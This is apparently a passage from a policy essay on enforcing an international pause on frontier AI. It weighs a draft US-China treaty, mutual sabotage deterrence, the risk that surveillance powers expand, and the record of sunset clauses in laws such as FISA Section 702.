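The draft cites nuclear secrecy and American encryption controls among its precedents for these limits, but neither stopped the knowledge from spreading. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, and does not guarantee that it will work. American courts have never settled how far the government may restrict scientific ideas or source code, so a ban on publishing algorithms would face a serious constitutional challenge.

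Whether this enforcement would be authoritarian depends on the country. Officials would watch data centres and thousands of specialists rather than a whole population. In the United States, an accused researcher could have a trial, and voters could elect a Congress that opposed the treaty. A Chinese researcher would have neither protection. The draft would thus call for a government without independent courts to punish people for research, as China did with He Jiankui.

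### Could a country refuse or leave?

The United States and China would initially form the council that runs the draft treaty, and each could veto the council's decisions. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, allowed no veto over punishing violators. Keeping the veto makes it easier for the two governments to join but weakens the inspections.

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. Chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait 108 hours. But the council could order an inspection only by consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies, satellites and informants, and might take the refusal as proof of cheating.

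Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on outsiders by cutting off trade in CFCs. Countries that joined could run existing models on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues expect that most governments would join if the two largest powers agreed. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

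As a last resort, the draft would let any member take "protective actions" against a country, whether or not that country had joined, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol had nothing like this. Governments should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. After that they could sabotage the project with computer attacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not use the attack to change the regime or take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

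To leave the agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it afterwards if it resumed work. By contrast, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice and keep its reactors.

For most countries, the draft treaty comes close to a world government in one field, because they could not lawfully build advanced AI whether they joined or not. But nobody could compel the United States or China by a vote, and the treaty would last only as long as both wanted it.

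The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest historical case, with its declared sites, inspectors and occasional air strikes. But it leaves physicists free to study fission and lets five countries keep their bombs, while the draft would bind the two leading AI powers as well as everyone else. AI inspectors would also have to judge what a chip was doing, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and calculate what is missing.

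The draft asks for continuous verification at every declared site, while the IAEA spends only about eleven inspector-days a year at each site. The draft would also give the United States and China a complete list of each other's large groups of chips. Coe and Vaynman found that revealing this kind of information could make a government refuse inspection, because it would help an enemy choose targets. Scher and colleagues regard this exposure partly as an advantage, because others could quickly disable chips kept together in known places, which should discourage cheating.

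### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats could work without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that was supposed to prevent nuclear war.

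A rival might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply and then bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities. They think the basic situation already exists, because the great powers can now damage one another's data centres.

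Under this arrangement, states would use force against other states, with no court or council to judge the evidence. They would need no inspectors, interviews with researchers or new powers over their own citizens. AI progress might not stop, because each country could continue at whatever speed its rivals tolerated.

Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to how well sabotaging a rival's AI project would work. A government can usually tell when somebody has launched missiles at it, and it threatens to retaliate afterwards. Sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, when the government ordering it might know only that a data centre was busy. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer match, because Israel acted on a fear of what Iraq might do later. The raid apparently led Iraq to start the weapons programme it was meant to prevent.

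Osirak was also a single reactor. If AI training spread across many small sites, or if someone copied a finished model before the attack, there might be nothing useful to bomb. The draft treaty's last resort has the same weakness, but its lists of chips and limits on research are meant to prevent that situation.

| Proposal | Whom would enforcers watch? | Heaviest penalty | Limits on research or speech? | Courts or a vote? | Force against states? |
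|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Nobody | Lost reputation | On large training runs | No law to challenge | No |
| White House accord | Six companies, through auditors | Lost reputation | No | No law to challenge | No |
| State laws | The largest developers, through reports | Fines of a few million dollars | No | Yes | No |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers, from inside | Blocked training or release | On AI that improves AI | Yes | No |
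| Data centre moratorium | Builders | Halted construction | No | Yes | No |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Frontier developers | 20 years in prison, company dissolved | On advanced AI development | Yes | No |
| MIRI draft treaty | Data centres, chip factories, researchers | Set by each country; air strikes on violators | Yes | In democracies | Yes |
| Mutual sabotage | Rivals' projects, by spying | Air strikes | No | No | Yes |

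### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The United States and China, whose consent the treaty would need, have barely begun to discuss AI. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither accepted any way of checking this. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, according to a note in Amodei's November essay. There is no public sign that the two governments are negotiating inspections or limits on training.

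A hotline could help one government explain an accident before another mistook it for an attack. In 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States set one up and also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they could already detect from abroad. Scher and colleagues include AI hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately. In their five-stage plan, governments would next warn each other of major training runs and exchange the locations of their data centres. They would test ways to check each other's chip use only in the third stage.

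## Would the powers created for an AI pause stay limited?

Inspectors who start by watching a few data centres might later watch researchers and ordinary computer owners too. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models and build narrow ones, such as models that predict protein shapes. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing this would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*.

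Hodak's objection is weak for the first few years, when few organisations would have enough chips to break the rule, but it is more convincing as a forecast of what might come later. Demands can also grow before a pause even begins, as Hendrycks's did. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules but now wants "a more blunt intervention" because companies blocked those rules for years.

### From data centres to researchers

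Better algorithms would push officials to extend their powers. Carlsmith suggests writing the rules from the start so that the limits on compute tighten as algorithms improve. Each tighter limit would cover smaller computers and more owners.

Even the early stage would reveal more about private life than nuclear inspections do. Inspectors can track uranium without learning what people do with the electricity it produces, but inspectors who check what a data centre is running might see the work of hospitals, banks and newspapers that rent its chips.

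Carlsmith finds the policing of chips somewhat scary and the policing of research much more alarming. Officials can count the chips in a data centre without knowing who the owner talks to, but a better algorithm may start with a few people and some small experiments. To be highly confident that nobody was working on one, officials would have to know what capable programmers read, write and run on their own machines. Carlsmith thinks this surveillance would be frightening even if AI carried it out and hid most private material from human officials.

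Rival governments would feel the most pressure to go further. If neither could check the other's research, each might assume the other was continuing in secret and do the same. They would then race on algorithms while still keeping their agreement on chips, and each would have reason to demand more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues call the research restrictions in their draft treaty narrowly targeted, but write that these may eventually expand.

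Officials can also stretch a power without changing the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and most people learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013.

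NIH's rules on recombinant DNA show that enforcement does not always grow. But AI would become easier to develop in secret during a pause, so enforcers would probably ask for more power each year. In response, Carlsmith would accept a shorter pause that relies mainly on compute limits, because he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety work.

### Can a regulator approve AI without owning it?

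Carlsmith thinks a national AI regulator could work like the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, which approve airliners and medicines that other people make. Before taking a risky step, a company would submit a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-based argument that the step is safe. Neutral officials would then decide whether the company could proceed, and would keep its methods secret from competitors. Companies could keep competing, and the regulator would never control a model.

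A regulator with this power could still abuse it, for instance by refusing approval to a company that had criticised the president. Carlsmith replies that governments already have such power over many new technologies. The reply is reasonable for a country with independent courts, where the company could sue.

Rival states have no neutral party to play this role. Suppose the United States wanted to train a new model and took its safety case to an international body. Some of the staff would be Chinese, or might secretly work for China, so American officials would expect their best methods to leak at once. If China also had a hidden AI project, the leak would speed up that project and shorten the time a pause could last. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American staff.

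Governments could avoid the problem in several ways, each with drawbacks. They could share their methods freely, but then the leading country would lose its lead. They could merge their work into one international project, which would then hold the world's most powerful AI. Or one country could become strong enough, perhaps with the help of its own AI, to impose limits on the rest. Carlsmith worries especially about this last option, even if the country is a democracy, because one government would control both the rules and the strongest models.

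A plain halt avoids most of this, because nobody has to judge a rival's safety case if large training runs are illegal. The draft treaty takes roughly that approach. It postpones deciding who would approve new models until researchers think they can build them safely. The American and Chinese governments would probably have to decide then.

### Would a halt ever end?

Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium became a permanent phase-out, and an AI pause might also become permanent. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks this is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as they say. She also thinks stopping AI too much would do far less harm than failing to stop dangerous AI soon.

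The blog post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues the opposite. AI improves quickly because investors keep spending more on it, but they are easily frightened. A pause would drive their money elsewhere, and afterwards AI would advance only through the slow improvement of computer chips. The blogger thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction.

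The history supports Grace if "too long" means forever. Companies that expected to profit from supersonic flight and nuclear power got governments to loosen the rules, and far more money is at stake in AI. But the supersonic ban lasted about 52 years, and American regulators issued no reactor permits for 34 years. An AI halt could therefore end, as Grace expects, but only after several decades.

Carlsmith offers a way to judge when a pause has lasted too long. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only when it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily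 achieve that each year for several years, but perhaps not for decades. Bostrom argued in 2026 for a delay of a few years at most, considering only the interests of people now alive.

The condition for ending a pause therefore matters a great deal, because a condition that nobody can meet would turn the pause into a ban. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, since a halt could then continue after it had started to do more harm than good.

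The fear that a pause would never end is hard to reconcile with the fear that it would need ever harsher policing. If investors lost interest, as wolajacy predicts, fewer people would try to break the rule. If they stayed interested, officials would face more evasion, but a rich lobby would also push to end the pause. A pause could be both permanent and harsh if the government no longer had to listen to that lobby, so elections and courts would matter more than the original wording of the law.

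### Does AI concentrate more power than a pause would?

Nora Belrose objected in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the current path. They expect AI to make mass surveillance, propaganda and police repression much more effective. A few people who controlled a superintelligence might not need the soldiers, police and officials whom past dictators relied on and who sometimes refused to obey.

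Power over AI is already concentrated in a few American companies. Competition and open-weight models spread some of it, because other developers catch up within months. That would help little if the leader's AI could improve itself much faster during those months.

Scher and colleagues do not estimate either risk, so their comparison is a judgement. It also depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence, while their main reason for the treaty is that nobody knows how. The two worries are compatible, because researchers might solve the problem of control before anyone solves the political problem of keeping a superintelligence from a dictator. But the more certain someone is that superintelligence would escape human control, the less the risk of a dictator using it matters to the argument.

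The comparison depends mainly on whether governments would stop too. If inspectors could enter military data centres, a pause would keep stronger AI from rulers as well as companies. If governments exempted themselves, a pause would leave them with the only AI still improving, which could be worse than no pause. Either way, governments would keep today's models, which are already useful for surveillance. The claim is therefore plausible for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, but much less so for a halt that binds only companies.

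Carlsmith leaves open whether restraint would concentrate or disperse power overall. A pause could give countries time to adapt their checks and balances to AI. He also points out that a government that does not fear losing control of AI might join a pause anyway, to stop a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy.

### Would democracies fall behind?

Dario Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, yet his September plan included working with such governments. He acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose their advantage through restraint. In principle, a treaty could hold every country at its current position, but in practice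 the United States would probably lose some or all of its lead during a pause. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up that lead.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing.

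*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a similar plan for a single company. The company would stop training frontier models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Irving admits that the company would struggle to decide when to resume, because evidence about its rivals' intentions would be ambiguous.

A trial pause of a few months would reduce the American lead over China by a limited amount. By one estimate China is up to nine months behind, so a three-month halt might use up a third of the lead. The United States would keep its large advantage in compute, which would help it recover, and Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. A one-sided halt of several years would be far more dangerous, since the leader could lose its advantage in algorithms and perhaps in chips.

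Democracies would also find it harder to cheat than authoritarian states would. American employees can talk to reporters and sue the government, whereas the Soviet Union hid a huge germ weapons programme for 17 years. A pause that included both kinds of state would therefore need better inspections than one among democracies alone.

### Do expiry dates work?

Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses as one way to stop the institutions behind a pause from becoming entrenched. These clauses end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, and governments have often put them in security laws. According to the foreword to a 2022 report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, sunset clauses help controversial laws pass by reassuring critics, but few people have studied them seriously.

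Expiry dates had mixed success in limiting Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Congress renewed the section seven times before restricting the collection of phone records in 2015. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that this reform required both the approaching deadline and Snowden's leaks. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* says that Congress might have left the phone programme unchanged without the deadline. The section lapsed in March 2020, when politicians could not agree on another renewal.

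A more recent test is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. It had about 350,000 targets in 2025. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal. Congress has generally used these renewals to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

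The agencies also collect Americans' messages to the targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. A court opinion published in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although the programme is meant to gather foreign intelligence. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's stricter approval procedures into law, but also required more kinds of companies to hand over data. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

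On 11 June 2026 the House of Representatives refused to extend Section 702, a surveillance law, and the next day it lapsed for the first time. The surveillance continued, and companies must still hand over the data. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that a court approved another year of collection in March, and that this approval stays valid until March 2027 despite the lapse. In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and some senators wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

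Other countries' records vary too. In October 2016 the British House of Commons agreed without debate to keep the government's power to restrict the movements of terrorism suspects. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) cautions that a renewal does not prove the clause failed, since the power may have been useful. Australia's parliament repeatedly renewed a power to detain people for questioning that the security service had never used, and repealed it only in 2020. But most of Britain's temporary Covid powers expired on schedule in 2022. It was clear that the emergency had passed, and it might be less clear when the danger from AI has.

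Berman argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that sunset clauses do harm. Legislators who worry about a harsh law vote for it because it will expire, then fail to correct it later. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports a similar complaint, that an expiry date is the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad laws through parliament. Berman wrote before the 2015 reform and the 2026 lapse, which show that Congress sometimes does use the deadline.

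Powers may be more likely to expand when the law granting them has no expiry date. The 2001 law that authorised war against those behind the September 11 attacks had none, and presidents went on to use it against groups that had no part in the attacks. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that an expiry date would almost certainly have narrowed the law.

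On this evidence, an expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to limit a power, and they succeed mainly when they know how officials have used it. *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws* (De Vries and Molloy) similarly concludes that expiry clauses restore accountability only if legislators carry out a good, evidence-based review. A pause law would need to require officials to publish figures on inspections, interviews and searches. It would also need to end inspectors' access and require disposal of their records on the expiry date, or surveillance could continue after the law expires, as it has under Section 702.

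A restraint with an expiry date can still last a long time. Congress has renewed its one-year block on trials of heritable gene editing every year since 2015. But a fixed end date in a treaty between rival states could encourage each side to prepare to race once the treaty ended. Legislators could instead make domestic search powers expire every year or two unless renewed, while the limit on training stayed in place until governments agreed to lift it.

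### Courts, definitions and inspections

Courts correct governments slowly. Carol Bond waited about seven years for the courts to throw out a chemical weapons charge over a private quarrel. Courts also work better when they examine individual cases. Under Section 702 of FISA, a court approves a whole surveillance programme once a year and does not rule on each target, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). US law on chemical inspections is stricter, because officials need a warrant when a plant's operator refuses them entry. An AI law could require warrants in the same way for server rooms, and certainly for homes.

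Bond's case also shows why a pause law would need narrow definitions. A limit stated in FLOP or number of chips is much harder to stretch than a ban on "dangerous" AI, but it soon goes out of date as algorithms improve. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. Its members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. A legislature could similarly let regulators lower the limit for data centres but require a new law before anyone inspected households or restricted another field of research.

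Carlsmith would also divide oversight among several independent bodies. The joint nuclear agency of Argentina and Brazil shows that shared control can last, but such control protects only those who have a share in it. The draft treaty's council would start with two members, the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the rules because this makes the treaty more flexible. Both members could protect themselves with their vetoes, but a researcher in Brazil or India would depend on their restraint.

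Inspectors can also work without learning everything. Chemical inspectors already set their instruments to show only matches with a list of relevant substances. No proven method can yet recognise forbidden uses of AI chips while revealing nothing about permitted ones. The slow connections proposed in the draft treaty come closer, because inspectors would not need to see what customers were doing. Scher and colleagues also hope that reliable monitoring devices built into chips would mean fewer inspections. Neither method helps with research, since an official can't tell whether a scientist is doing forbidden work without asking what she is working on.
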